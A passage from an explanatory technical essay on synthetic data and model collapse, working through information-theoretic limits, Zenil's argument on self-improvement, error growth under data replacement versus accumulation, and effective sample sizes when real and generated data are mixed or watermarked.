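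*Why Synthetic Data Works*, a short mathematical note, measures the value of outside information by how much it changes the model's distribution, using an average KL divergence. If a model assigns probability 1/4 to each of four answers, an answer key that identifies the correct one provides 2 bits. Without outside information, the distribution does not change, so the value is zero.

Li and colleagues' evidence comes from case studies. Besides the judge that drifted when trained on its own verdicts, they describe one that was merely noisy. It checked responses against a list of requirements. When they had it score 1,000 responses 16 times each, its verdicts on the individual requirements were the same all 16 times for only 24% of the responses. They report that training with this judge still generalised well to new kinds of task. They attribute this to random errors cancelling over many updates,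 whereas systematic ones add up. That may be right, but a response earned the reward only if it met every requirement, and the 24% figure doesn't show how often that overall verdict changed.

In another case, the outside signal was sound, but the learner used length and style as a shortcut. The researchers trained a judge of correctness on right answers only from the Gemini family of models, and wrong answers only from the MiMo family. Gemini's answers were longer. The judge learned to recognise length and style, so its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test set stopped improving. Accuracy rose again once the researchers rebalanced the sources. $I(X;S \mid D)$ is therefore an upper limit on what a signal can contribute, and a learner may take in much less.

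The inequality shows that a closed loop cannot produce a gain, but not that it must produce a loss. To call collapse "a predicted outcome" of such a loop, Li and colleagues also rely on finite samples, limited capacity and imperfect training. The size of the loss varies by case, and in the coin example one closed step raised the variance by only 0.01%. They call the framework mainly qualitative. It does not predict how many examples a pipeline needs or explain how a verifier's errors spread through repeated training. They base their broader thesis, that models learn whichever part of a signal is most efficient to learn, on the case studies and known tendencies of neural networks, not on the inequality.

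### A checklist of hidden inputs

The condition for a closed loop suggests checking whether the next training set would change if the current model stayed the same but the truth were different, for example if the right answer to question 17 were B instead of C. If any line would change, information enters the loop where the change begins. Claims of unaided improvement often fail this test at one of the following places.

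- Prompts written by people. A set of mathematics questions tells the model which problems matter and roughly how hard they are. Some prompts also contain worked examples, which are real data under another name.
- Filters. A rule that discards garbled, repetitive or overlong text expresses its author's knowledge of what good text looks like, even if nobody checks a single answer.
- Answer keys. These count whether they supply a training target, a reward or only a decision about which solutions to keep. A key also counts if the developers use it to decide when to stop training.
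- Tools. A search engine can bring in facts that the model has never seen. A calculator brings in the results of computation, which the model could in principle have worked out.
- A stronger teacher. If another model writes or corrects the examples, the student gains access to the teacher's training data at one remove. Strength alone does not guarantee a benefit: *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) reports that models gained most from their own output, and more from relatives than from stronger but unrelated models.
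- The choice of which run to keep. Picking one run out of 16 on the strength of a real test brings in at most 4 bits, but those bits may decide whether the project has a working model. The choice also flatters the result. If the runs differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 16 will on average score about 1.8 points above the mean. A second test on new questions would remove that advantage.

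*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training* (Gan and Liu, 2025) traces several of these inputs through one pipeline. Developers turn a task description and some real examples into a prompt, a generating model responds, and a curation step revises the response. The paper bounds the gap between a student's measured loss on the generated data and its true loss on the task. Part of the bound shrinks as the generated data set grows. The rest is the largest possible loss multiplied by the sum of two total variation distances, one between the task distribution and the generator's distribution, and one between the generator's distribution and that of the curated data. If the maximum loss is 1 and the distances are 0.10 and 0.05, the bound cannot fall below 0.15, no matter how much data the model generates.

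Gan and Liu attribute the benefit to an "information gain" from the generator, which they define as the entropy of its output minus the information the output shares with the prompt. A generator of random digits would score highly, since its output has high entropy and shares little information with the prompt. To judge a claim about improvement, one needs to know how much information the output carries about the truth.

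A reader can use the checklist to ask whoever makes the claim about the weekly loop for the missing details: who wrote the problems, whether anything checked the million solutions, and whether someone compared several versions of the model each week and continued with the best.

### Zenil's argument about the singularity

Hector Zenil, who works on algorithmic information theory, argued in 2026 that a model training autonomously on its own distribution has no built-in direction of improvement. He argued that it tends towards a degenerate fixed point, where its output has lost its variety and further training leaves the model unchanged. He was arguing against the idea of a technological singularity, in which machines improve themselves at an accelerating and eventually unpredictable rate.

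The first step concerns a model with unlimited samples and perfect training. If the current model's distribution is $Q$ and its successor's is $R$, the successor's average log-loss on the current model's output is

$$H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, R)$$

Training cannot change the entropy $H(Q)$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $R = Q$, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. Every distribution, good or bad, is then a fixed point.

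The degeneration comes from finite samples. Suppose each generation draws $N$ samples and adopts their frequencies as its new distribution. The probability that two draws differ, a simple measure of diversity, is multiplied on average by $1 - 1/N$ per generation. An outcome missing from one generation's samples can never return, so eventually only one outcome is left. With one generation a week and a million samples in each, expected diversity would take about 693,000 weeks to halve, or more than 13,000 years. Real networks can deteriorate much faster because they fit their data imperfectly, and this calculation leaves out those errors.

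Outside data can eliminate a model's error even as its share shrinks toward zero, provided the share shrinks slowly enough. Zenil considers a model that mixes a share $\alpha_t$ of the true distribution into each generation and fits the mixture exactly, which multiplies its distance from the truth by $1 - \alpha_t$. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on drive the error to zero, while shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on never reduce it below half its initial size.

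So the argument for degeneration applies to loops in which each model imitates the last, a limited sample of output replaces all older data, nothing selects or scores that output, and outside data is absent or fades too quickly. Zenil himself excludes systems that learn chess by playing against themselves, because the rules decide who wins. He also excludes systems that submit proofs to a checker or time their programs on a real machine. STaR and R1-Zero fall outside the argument for the same reason.

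The mathematics supports Zenil's conclusion that a model's ability to generate its own training data does not show that it can improve itself without limit. We can't infer from this that no singularity is near, because developers already train models with tests, tools and new data, and Zenil states that he derives no date or probability.

He also argues that open-ended improvement needs "symbolic model synthesis", which means constructing programs, equations or causal models whose consequences can be tested independently. In his experiment, two independently checked loops far outperformed a closed one. This is good evidence for the value of fresh data, because each cycle of a checked loop revealed one true bit of the hidden sequence. It gives little support for the claim that the models must be symbolic, because all three loops searched through explicit programs. Showing that the programs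 were necessary would require a comparison with a non-symbolic learner that received the same bits.

### Information is not performance

The inequality does not by itself limit what self-training can achieve, for two reasons. The first is that it bounds information, while most claims of improvement are about scores.

A model can raise its score without new information by always giving the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, as in the earlier example of the four-answer question. Its score can also fall without any loss of information. If a model with a perfect score on yes-or-no questions swapped yes and no in every answer, it would score zero but still contain the same information.

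The inequality limits the best score that anyone could reach from the same data. Suppose the coin's true probability of heads is 0.6. A model that predicts heads 60% of the time is right on $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of flips. One that always predicts heads is right on 60%, and no rule based on the 100 flips can expect to do better. A closed loop can move a model towards this limit but not past it, and how much the model can improve depends on how badly it was using its information before.

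*Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) studies this gap for classifiers. The inequality implies that cleaning or compressing an image cannot add information about what it shows. But the paper proves, in the setting it analyses, that for any finite number of training examples, some reduction of the data's dimensions makes the trained classifier more accurate. A limited learner benefits because it has fewer quantities to estimate. In the earlier example of 1,000 parameters and 100,000 examples, the total squared error would fall from 0.01 to 0.001 if 900 of the parameters were irrelevant and the processing removed them. Knowing which 900 to remove may be outside information, so the checklist applies to this step too.

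Language models can show the same separation. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, models trained on text they had generated from only a start-of-document marker, without task prompts, verifiers, reward models or teachers. In a favourable setting, benchmark scores held steady or rose, while the models became much less able to reproduce held-out passages word for word and gave the true continuations a lower probability. This is consistent with the models losing detail while getting better at using what remains. But if the researchers found the favourable setting by comparing benchmark scores, that choice brought in outside information.

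### Information is not computation

The second gap is that mutual information doesn't measure the work needed to use the information. The number 8,051 completely determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so someone who has the number already has all the information about them, but she still has to find them. For a number with hundreds of digits, finding them can be beyond any existing computer, even though the missing information is still zero bits.

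Zenil illustrates the point with a long list of zeros that contains a single 1. In a list of a million entries, the position of the 1 takes about 19.9 bits to specify, and the full list contains all of that information. A reader who has checked half of the entries has gained about 10.5 bits on average. Checking more entries gives her more usable information, although the list has not changed.

In mathematics and games this gap can be so wide that the inequality sets no useful limit. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, and the axioms and rules of a formal system determine which of its proofs are valid. If the data include those rules, $I(X;D)$ is already as large as it can be.

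This also complicates the criterion of Li and colleagues. A proof checker is one of their main examples of an outside signal, but its verdict follows from the rules and the proof, so $I(X;S \mid D)$ is zero for a learner that has the rules and unlimited computing power. The checker helps a real model because it reliably does a computation that the model cannot, or does not, do itself. The loop is still open in the sense used here, since the verdict comes from outside the model, but the verdict adds only the result of a computation, not a new fact about the world. A forecast has to treat computed results and measurements of the world separately, because the supply of checked proofs can grow with computing power, while measurements arrive only as fast as someone can make them.

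## Calculate how error grows on the model's own output

For simple models, exact formulas show how much accuracy a closed loop loses, whereas the data-processing inequality does not determine how much information it loses. The loss of accuracy depends mainly on whether each generation discards the older data.

### One mean, estimated again and again

Suppose an instrument gives readings with a Gaussian distribution around an unknown true value $\theta$, with a known variance of 1. A first model estimates $\theta$ by averaging $n$ real readings, so its error $\varepsilon_1$ has variance $1/n$. The model then generates $n$ artificial readings around its estimate, and a second model trains on those.

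Under replacement, the second model averages only the artificial readings. Its estimate is the first estimate plus a new, independent error $\varepsilon_2$ of the same typical size. Each later generation repeats the step:

$$\hat\theta_t = \hat\theta_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t = \theta + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$$

The variances of independent errors add, so after $t$ generations the error variance is $t/n$, or $t$ times that of the first fit. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) describes this as a random walk, because each generation's estimate moves in a random direction from the previous one, with no tendency to return to the true value.

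Under accumulation, the model of generation $t$ averages all $t$ batches. The average of the first $t-1$ batches is the previous estimate, and the newest batch averages to the previous estimate plus $\varepsilon_t$. Therefore

$$\hat\theta_t = \frac{(t-1)\,\hat\theta_{t-1} + (\hat\theta_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t)}{t} = \hat\theta_{t-1} + \frac{\varepsilon_t}{t}$$

The walk continues, but its steps shrink. The error variance is

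$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{t^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{1}{n} \approx \frac{1.645}{n}$$

however many generations follow. The table compares the arrangements for $n = 10{,}000$ and 100 generations.

| Training data | Error variance relative to the first fit | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| First fit, 10,000 real readings | 1 | 0.010 |
| Replacement, 10,000 readings per generation | 100 | 0.100 |
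| Replacement, with batches of 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and so on | 5.19 | 0.023 |
| Accumulation | 1.63 | 0.013 |
| 100 batches, all real | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Accumulation prevents collapse in this example, since the typical error never exceeds that of the first fit by more than 28%, but it does not improve the estimate. The hundredth model has trained on a million readings, as many as in the last row, yet its typical error is about 13 times larger than that row's. Stopping after the first fit would give a more accurate estimate and avoid 99 rounds of training.

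Under accumulation, the second generation contributes 39% of all the variance that the loop will ever add, and the first ten generations together contribute 85%. The formula therefore predicts that the error curve will level off even for a loop that learns nothing.

A chain can still end closer to the truth than it started by luck, because a later error may cancel an earlier one. Xu and colleagues ask how likely this is. For the single mean under replacement, a short calculation gives the probability that generation $t$ is closer to the truth than the first fit as $\arctan(2/\sqrt{t-1})/\pi$. This is 35% for the second generation and 6% for the hundredth. Under accumulation, the hundredth model is closer than the first 38% of the time. Identifying the chains that improved would require a test on real data, and the loop would then no longer be closed. If the model estimates a thousand such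 means, its total squared error almost never falls, because a thousand new errors rarely cancel enough of the old ones.

### Larger batches and biased estimates

A developer who discards old data can slow the walk by generating more data each time. If the generations train on batches of sizes $n_1, n_2, \dots$, the variance is $1/n_1 + 1/n_2 + \dots$, which stays bounded only if the sum converges. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider batches that grow in proportion to the generation number, so that each model sees as many examples as it would under accumulation. The sum is then $\frac{1}{n}(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots)$, which grows logarithmically (third row of the table). This is far slower than with constant batches, but the error still has no upper limit.

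Xu and colleagues show that for unbiased estimates, the batch size must grow faster than linearly with the generation number to keep the variance bounded. If the batch size grows as the square of the generation number, the variance is the same as under accumulation, but the hundredth generation needs 100 million readings instead of the million that accumulation needs. If it doubles every generation, the variance never exceeds twice that of the first fit, but the twenty-first generation needs about 10 billion readings. The extra readings limit the added error but don't make the estimate better than the first fit.

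Bias accumulates faster than random error because biased steps all point the same way. Suppose each fit overestimates the mean by 0.005, half the typical error of the first fit. After 100 generations of replacement, these overestimates add up to 0.5, five times the accumulated random error. In the case Xu and colleagues analyse, the bias shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the batch size $n$. They prove that the batch size must then grow faster than the square of the generation number to prevent collapse.

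The $\pi^2/6$ limit also does not hold when there is a fixed bias. Under accumulation, the recursion above gives a total bias of $0.005 \times (1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1t)$, because each generation copies the previous overestimate into its new batch. After 100 generations the bias is 0.026, twice the random error, and it keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of generations. The total error therefore stays bounded only if the errors average out to zero or the biases shrink fast enough as the data set grows. More data cannot remove the bias of a model that is too simple for its task.

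### How variety disappears

So far we have assumed that the variance of the readings is known. If the model has to estimate the variance too, its output can become less varied over the generations. Xu and colleagues study a Gaussian with a known mean, where each generation re-estimates the variance from $n$ samples of the previous model's output. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages exactly 1, yet the variance shrinks in almost every chain of generations, because percentage losses and gains of equal size do not cancel when multiplied. For example, a variance that falls by 50% and then rises by 50% ends at 75% of its starting value.

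In their simulation, with 100 samples per generation and a starting variance of 1, about 10% of 10,000 chains had a variance below 0.05 after 100 generations, and over 70% did after 500. In a few chains the variance grew instead, and the largest exceeded 10,000. The average squared error therefore becomes very large even as the typical model's outputs become nearly identical. Their formula for this average, $(1 + 2/n)^t - 1$, gives about 20,000 after 500 generations, while the simulation gave just over 12,000. An average dominated by such rare chains is hard to estimate even from 10,000 runs, and it is a poor guide to the one chain that a developer would train. Xu and colleagues therefore define collapse by what happens with high probability rather than by average error.

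Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculate how quickly the spread vanishes when each generation re-estimates both the mean and the variance. If the first fit has standard deviation $\sigma_0$, the probability that the standard deviation still exceeds $s$ after $k$ rounds of replacement is at most

$$\frac{\sigma_0}{s}\exp\left(-\frac{k}{4n-1}\right)$$

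The number of rounds needed for a given loss of spread thus grows in proportion to $n$. With 10,000 samples per generation, the bound guarantees a tenfold loss, with 95% probability, only after about 212,000 rounds. The typical standard deviation after $k$ rounds shrinks roughly as $e^{-k/(2n)}$, so a typical chain loses that much spread after about 46,000 rounds. As the spread approaches zero, the mean stops moving, and the chain ends up repeating a single value that is usually wrong.

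For a language model, the equivalent loss is that words disappear. Suppose each generation counts how often every word occurs in its training text and writes a new text of the same length with those frequencies. Each copy of a rare word leaves on average one copy in the next text, but the actual number varies, and with probability of about 37% it leaves none. The word is gone once the lines of descent from all its original copies have died out. Suresh and colleagues prove that the probability that it survives $k$ rounds is at least

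$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\text{count}}{k}\right)$$

where the count is the number of times it occurred in the real data. A word seen 100 times survives 10 rounds with a probability of at least 99.995%, 100 rounds with at least 63%, and 1,000 rounds with at least 9.5%. Their exact factor is close to $2/k$ for large $k$, not $1/k$, which raises the last two figures to about 86% and 18%. A word seen only once has about a 2% chance of lasting 100 rounds.

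The expected count of every word stays the same, so the words that survive must become more common on average to offset those that vanish. If a word seen once lasts 100 rounds, it occurs on average about 50 times by then. The final text has a smaller vocabulary, and some formerly rare words are much too common in it.

Suresh and colleagues tested the bounds on Wikipedia text, using models that predict each word from counts of short word sequences. They produced a million tokens in each generation. The number of distinct tokens stayed close to the calculated range, even for the longer sequences that the theory does not cover.

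Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, calculate how many generations replacement takes to reach the end state in Zenil's argument, where the model gives only one continuation of a fixed piece of text. They prove that, with $n$ samples per generation, the expected number is between order $n$ and order $n^2$. For two equally likely continuations and 1,000 samples per generation, their bounds are 1,000 and about 500,000 generations. Their simulations suggest that the expected number is of order $n$. The same process describes gene frequencies in population genetics, where the standard approximation gives about 1,390 generations for this example.

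In these formulas, $n$ counts only the samples that follow one particular piece of text, so collapse may be faster than the size of the whole training set suggests. A training set of a million solutions may contain a given opening only 50 times. A model that kept a separate frequency table for every opening would then lose its variety after that opening in tens of generations. Neural networks do not keep such tables, so this estimate does not predict how fast they decline.

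Seddik and colleagues also find that each continuation becomes the sole survivor with a probability equal to its original share. Suppose the model in the weekly loop has a pass rate of 30% on every mathematics question, and each generation copies the answer frequencies in the last one's output. Eventually, the model would give one fixed answer to each question, and that answer would be right for about 30% of the questions. The model could initially solve any of the questions in a few attempts, but it would end up unable to solve about 70% of them, however often it tried. A benchmark that allows only one attempt per question would not detect this loss, because the expected average score stays at 30% throughout.

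### Why the error stays bounded in linear regression

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the $\pi^2/6$ result for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. The real labels are $y = x \cdot w^* + \text{noise}$, where $w^*$ holds the $d$ true weights and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates the weights from $T$ examples by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared prediction errors. Its predictions, plus fresh noise, become new labels for the same inputs, and the next model trains on the old and new labels together.

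Their proof expresses each model as the truth plus a sum of all the noise so far. If $X$ is the table of inputs and $E_i$ the noise in the labels of round $i$, then

$$\hat w_t = w^* + (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\left(E_1 + \frac{E_2}{2} + \dots + \frac{E_t}{t}\right)$$

The proof is by induction. Because every round uses the same inputs, the least-squares fit to all the labels is the average of the fits to each round's labels. The first $t-1$ fits average to $\hat w_{t-1}$, and the newest fit equals $\hat w_{t-1}$ plus the effect of the newest noise. This is the same recursion as for the single mean, so the newest noise enters with weight $1/t$.

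The noise of different rounds is independent, so squaring and averaging leaves only the terms $1/i^2$. For independent Gaussian inputs of unit variance and $T \ge d+2$, the expected squared prediction error beyond the unavoidable noise is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\left(1 + \frac14 + \dots + \frac{1}{t^2}\right)$$

Under replacement, the bracket becomes $t$, as Dohmatob and colleagues had proved earlier. With 100 weights, 10,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, the first fit has an error of 0.0101. After 100 generations, the error is 0.0165 under accumulation and 1.01 under replacement, slightly more than the noise variance.

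The error can be large even when it is bounded. With 110 examples for the same 100 weights, the first fit has an error of about 11, which can rise to about 18 with accumulation. The setting is also easier than a language model's, because the model generates only the labels and the inputs are the same real ones in every generation. A language model that writes its own training text generates all of it.

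### The same limit for other regular models

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the limit to exponential families. In these models, the parameters enter the log-probability only as weights on features of the data and through a normalising term. Examples include the Gaussian, binomial and Poisson distributions, and logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no answer. The result requires that, for large samples, the estimator's error is approximately an average of one contribution from each example. Maximum likelihood, the usual training rule for language models, meets this requirement under standard conditions, as does the sample median.

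Their argument reduces all these cases to a Gaussian one. When $n$ is large, the parameter error multiplied by $\sqrt n$ is approximately Gaussian. If one generation's estimate is slightly wrong, the averages of the data it generates shift by the error multiplied by the Fisher information. Fitting the next generation to those data in effect divides the shift by the Fisher information, so the new estimate recovers all of the old error and adds its own. The details of the model cancel out, and the error follows the same random walk already calculated for the single mean.

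Dey and Donoho express the result as efficiency, the fraction of the original real data that would give the same accuracy without any synthetic data. Under replacement, the efficiency after $t$ generations is $1/t$. Under accumulation, it never falls below $6/\pi^2$, or about 61%. In the example with 10,000 real readings, the hundredth model is as accurate as one fit to 100 real readings under replacement, or to about 6,100 under accumulation. They credit Awan and Cai with observing in 2020 that an estimate from one round of synthetic data has twice the variance of the original estimate.

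The same ratios apply to the excess log-loss. If a regular model's first fit is 0.01 nats above the lowest possible log-loss, the expected excess stays below about 0.0165 nats under accumulation with large samples.

They also simulate a compromise that takes less computation, in which each generation trains on $n$ examples drawn at random from everything accumulated so far. They estimate the mean of a Gaussian by the sample median, and the variance appears to level off above $\pi^2/6$ times its first value, but they could not tell whether it would keep rising slowly. When the mean is estimated by averaging instead, the recursion implies that the variance does level off, approaching $\pi^2/2 - 2$, or about 2.9, times that of the first fit. Each model then needs no more computation than the first, but its estimate is only about as accurate as one made from a third of the original data.

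Two of the theorem's assumptions limit what it implies for neural networks. Many networks end in a logistic layer, but the theorem treats the features entering that layer as given, whereas full training changes them. The theorem also fixes the number of generations and lets the number of examples per generation, and with it the amount of real data, grow without limit. It therefore does not cover the case where a real data set stays the same size and becomes a tiny share of the total.

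### When accumulation is enough, and when it fails

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, address this gap. They study repeated maximum likelihood under accumulation, with $n$ real examples at the start and $n$ generated ones added in each round. They ask when the procedure stays consistent, meaning that its error goes to zero as $n$ grows. Their theorem needs three groups of conditions:

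- Regularity. The true parameters lie in the interior of the allowed range, different parameters give different distributions, and changing the parameters never makes an impossible outcome possible.
- Smoothness. The log-probability of every outcome has three continuous derivatives in the parameters. Near the truth, the second and third derivatives are bounded, and extreme values of the first are very rare.
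- Information in every direction. Near the truth, the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix stays above some positive number, so the data reveal a change in any combination of parameters.

Under these conditions, take $d$ parameters, $T$ generations and an allowed failure probability $\delta$. If

$$n \ge c\,(\ln T + 1)^2\,\ln^2\!\left(\frac{7dT}{\delta}\right)$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the last model's parameters lie within $C\sqrt{\ln(4d/\delta)/n}$ of the truth. This limit does not grow with the number of generations, although the real share of the data falls to $1/T$. The required $n$ also rises slowly. For one parameter and $\delta = 0.05$, going from 100 generations to 10,000 raises it by a factor of about seven. The constants $c$ and $C$ depend on the model, and the theorem gives no values for them, so it establishes how the requirement grows but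 not how many examples a particular loop needs.

The proof again follows the random walk. In each generation, the old data pull the parameters towards their previous values. This pull grows with the amount of data, so the new error in generation $t$ moves the parameters by only about $1/t$ of the error's full size. The squares of these fractions add up to at most $\pi^2/6$, as before. The proof must also handle the fact that the strength of the pull depends on the same random samples as the errors. Barzilai and Shamir show that the resulting correction stays small as long as all the earlier models were close to the truth, and they prove this closeness one generation at a time.

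They also construct models for which accumulation fails, even though maximum likelihood works on real data. In the first construction, the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. The model has a parameter $\alpha$ whose true value is zero. When $\alpha$ is positive, the model gives a small probability, $\alpha/2$, to values between 2 and 3. Half of this probability is in a spike that gets extremely narrow as $\alpha$ grows. A second parameter sets the spike's position.

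The first fit sets $\alpha$ to half the gap between 1 and the largest real value, which is typically about $1/(2n)$. With $n = 10{,}000$, the fitted model is very close to the truth, with a total variation distance of at most about 0.001 with probability at least 99.99%. But each draw from this model has a probability of about $1/(4n)$ of falling between 2 and 3, so at least one of $n$ draws does so about 20% of the time. When that happens, the second fit can place the spike exactly on that value and choose a large $\alpha$ to make the spike as narrow as possible. At worst, this roughly halves the density at some of the other examples, but a narrow enough spike raises the density at the stray value by far more. The second model is then far from the truth, even though all the real data are still in its training set.

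This construction needs a different family of models for each sample size $n$. A second construction uses a single family in which collapse eventually happens for every $n$. The number of generations before collapse can grow arbitrarily slowly with $n$, for example in proportion to $\ln \ln n$, which less than doubles between a thousand samples and a trillion.

The two constructions disprove the claim that keeping the original data always prevents collapse, but they are weak evidence that ordinary models would fail this way. Both depend on tiny changes in a parameter causing enormous changes in the probability of some outcomes, and Barzilai and Shamir think a counterexample without such behaviour is unlikely.

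They also argue that neural networks satisfy the conditions of the positive theorem at least approximately. A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so the set of possible outcomes never changes, and common training techniques keep the parameters in a range where the log-probability changes smoothly. But large networks with redundant parameters violate the condition on the Fisher information, so the theorem as stated does not apply to them. Their predictions might still stay accurate, but that would need a separate proof.

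## Count the effective size of a mixed data set

Keeping old data limits the damage from training on generated data, but only new real data can keep reducing the error. On the web, new real data is now mixed with text that earlier models wrote, usually without labels to distinguish them. A real example provides less information in such a mixture than it would on its own, and estimation theory quantifies the difference.

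### Real samples hidden among generated ones

Kanabar and Gastpar study a learner that estimates the probabilities of $k$ symbols. It starts with $n_0$ real samples and releases an estimate. Each later batch $t$ contains $n_t$ new samples. Each sample comes from the true distribution with probability $\alpha_t$, and otherwise from the learner's latest estimate. The learner keeps every batch and has access to $\alpha_t$ and all its earlier estimates, but it is not told which samples are real.

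A learner that knew the sources could discard the generated samples. It would have about $\sum n_t\alpha_t$ real ones, and its minimax squared error would be of order one over that sum. Without the sources, in the main regime, the error is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sum_t n_t\,\alpha_t^2}$$

The denominator is the effective sample size. A batch of 10,000 samples with a real share of 10% contains about 1,000 real samples but has an effective size of only 100.

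A coin example shows where the extra factor comes from. Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.60 and the earlier model's estimate is 0.50. The mixed batch then gives heads with probability $0.1 \times 0.60 + 0.9 \times 0.50 = 0.51$. To estimate the true probability, the learner subtracts the model's known contribution of 0.45 from the observed frequency and divides the result by 0.1. This recovers 0.60 on average but multiplies the noise by ten. The frequency of heads in 10,000 flips has a standard error of 0.005, so the final estimate has a standard error of 0.05, about the same as from 100 real flips.

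Fisher information shows that no other unbiased rule for estimating $p$ would do better. The probability of heads in the mixture is $m = \alpha p + (1-\alpha)\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the earlier model's estimate. A small change in $p$ changes $m$ by $\alpha$ times as much, so one flip carries Fisher information $\alpha^2/(m(1-m))$ about $p$. When the earlier model is nearly right, this is about $\alpha^2$ times the information in a real flip.

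### When the real share is constant, and when it shrinks

If $\alpha$ stays constant, the effective size is $\alpha$ times the number of real samples. When $\alpha$ is 10%, the effective size is a tenth of that number, but the learner's squared error still falls in inverse proportion to the number of batches.

This holds only if the learner keeps the old batches. When each new batch replaces the last, with a fixed batch size $n$ and a fixed share $\alpha$, Kanabar and Gastpar prove that the worst-case error never falls below order $1/(n\alpha)$. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, reach a similar conclusion about choosing a model's variables. A fixed fraction of real labels in a data set of fixed size keeps part of the target correct, but it does not make the estimates more precise from one generation to the next.

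The loss grows without limit if the real share shrinks. Take equal batches with $\alpha_t = t^{-1/4}$, so the share is 100% in the first batch and 10% in the ten-thousandth. After 10,000 batches:

- The corpus contains $\sum t^{-1/4} \approx 1{,}330$ batches' worth of real data.
- Its effective size is $\sum t^{-1/2} \approx 200$ batches.

To halve the standard error from there, a learner needs about 6.3 times as many batches if the sources are known and 16 times as many if they are not.

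These sums leave out constant factors. The upper bound shows that a rule much like the coin calculation does at least as well as an estimate from 200 batches of purely real data. The lower bound's constant is 512 times smaller, and 1,330 is less than seven times 200, so the lower bound alone does not prove that the learner loses anything by the ten-thousandth batch. For a coin, though, the Fisher information of successive batches adds up even when later batches depend on earlier ones, so the van Trees inequality puts the limit near 200 batches, provided the earlier estimates were accurate.

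The upper and lower bounds agree in order of magnitude as long as $\alpha_t$ shrinks no faster than one over the effective size so far, which is true in this example. The bounds diverge when generated text grows faster. Suppose people write a million texts every year, while the real share halves each year. After 20 years the corpus has about 21 million real texts, but its effective size is under 2 million and has almost stopped growing. Here the lower bound does not rule out a better rule, whose effective size would grow with the square root of the number of real samples.

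### What a watermark recovers

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a model leaves in its output so that a detector can recognise it. Kanabar and Gastpar (2026), in *Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation*, calculate how much an imperfect detector helps. If $Q_1$ is the distribution of the detector's verdicts on real samples and $\bar Q$ is their distribution on the whole batch, the effective size of a batch becomes

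$$n\,\alpha^2\left(1 + \chi^2(Q_1 \,\|\, \bar Q)\right) = n\,\alpha^2 \sum_w \frac{Q_1(w)^2}{\bar Q(w)}$$

where $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the two distributions differ. The formula amounts to sorting the batch by verdict, working out the real share in each pile, and applying the squared count to each pile separately.

The table does this for a million samples and a detector that is wrong 5% of the time on both real and generated samples.

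| Real share | Effective size, no detector | With the detector | With known sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 64,500 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,530 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 18 | 1,000 |

The detector recovers most of the loss when 10% of the data is real, but very little when only 0.1% is. It can multiply the effective size by at most the reciprocal of its error rate, which is 20 here, whereas knowing exactly which examples are real multiplies it by $1/\alpha$. If real data keeps getting rarer, a watermark therefore changes the rate of learning only if the detector's error rate also shrinks.

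A detector does more harm by accepting generated samples as real than by rejecting real ones. If 1% of the samples are real, a detector that rejects every generated sample and half of the real ones gives an effective size of about 5,000. One that accepts every real sample and 5% of the generated ones gives about 1,700.

The calculation assumes that the watermark does not alter what the model writes and that the detector's error rates are available to the learner. Kanabar and Gastpar also propose masking, in which the learner occasionally releases a model that produces only one symbol, so any other symbol in the next batch must be real. Masking narrows the gap between the bounds when the share of real data falls very fast, but it requires sometimes releasing a useless model.

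### What minimising the training error cannot do

Ordinary training uses empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks whatever fits the pooled training data best. It ignores where each example came from, so it does none of this sorting or subtracting. When the task is to estimate a mean, ERM takes the plain average of the pooled data.

*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the variance of that average when each batch mixes real data with data centred on the previous estimate. If more than half of each batch is real, the variance falls as $1/t$ over $t$ batches, as it would with real data alone. If the real share $\alpha$ is less than half, the variance falls only as $t^{-2\alpha}$, so with 10% real data, halving it takes 32 times as many batches.

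Suppose one real batch is followed by 9,999 batches that are each 10% real. By the formula, the plain average of all the data is as accurate as about three real batches. Subtracting the earlier model's contribution, as in the coin example, would raise this effective size to about 101 batches, and knowing which samples are real would raise it to about 1,000. Using the plain average (ERM) therefore reduces the effective size by a factor of roughly 30, while the missing labels reduce it by a factor of about 10.

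In classification, ERM can stop improving altogether. Amin and colleagues construct a case with one rare point, which appears with probability $1/n$ when each batch has $n$ examples. The first batch misses it about 37% of the time, and the first model then has to guess its label. If the guess is wrong, each later example of the point carries either the true label or the model's wrong one. ERM follows the majority. When most labels come from the model, there is a positive chance that the wrong ones stay ahead forever, and the expected error never falls below

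$$\frac{1 - 2\alpha}{8n}$$

With a 10% real share and batches of 1,000, this floor is 0.0001. It is low, but further batches do not remove it.

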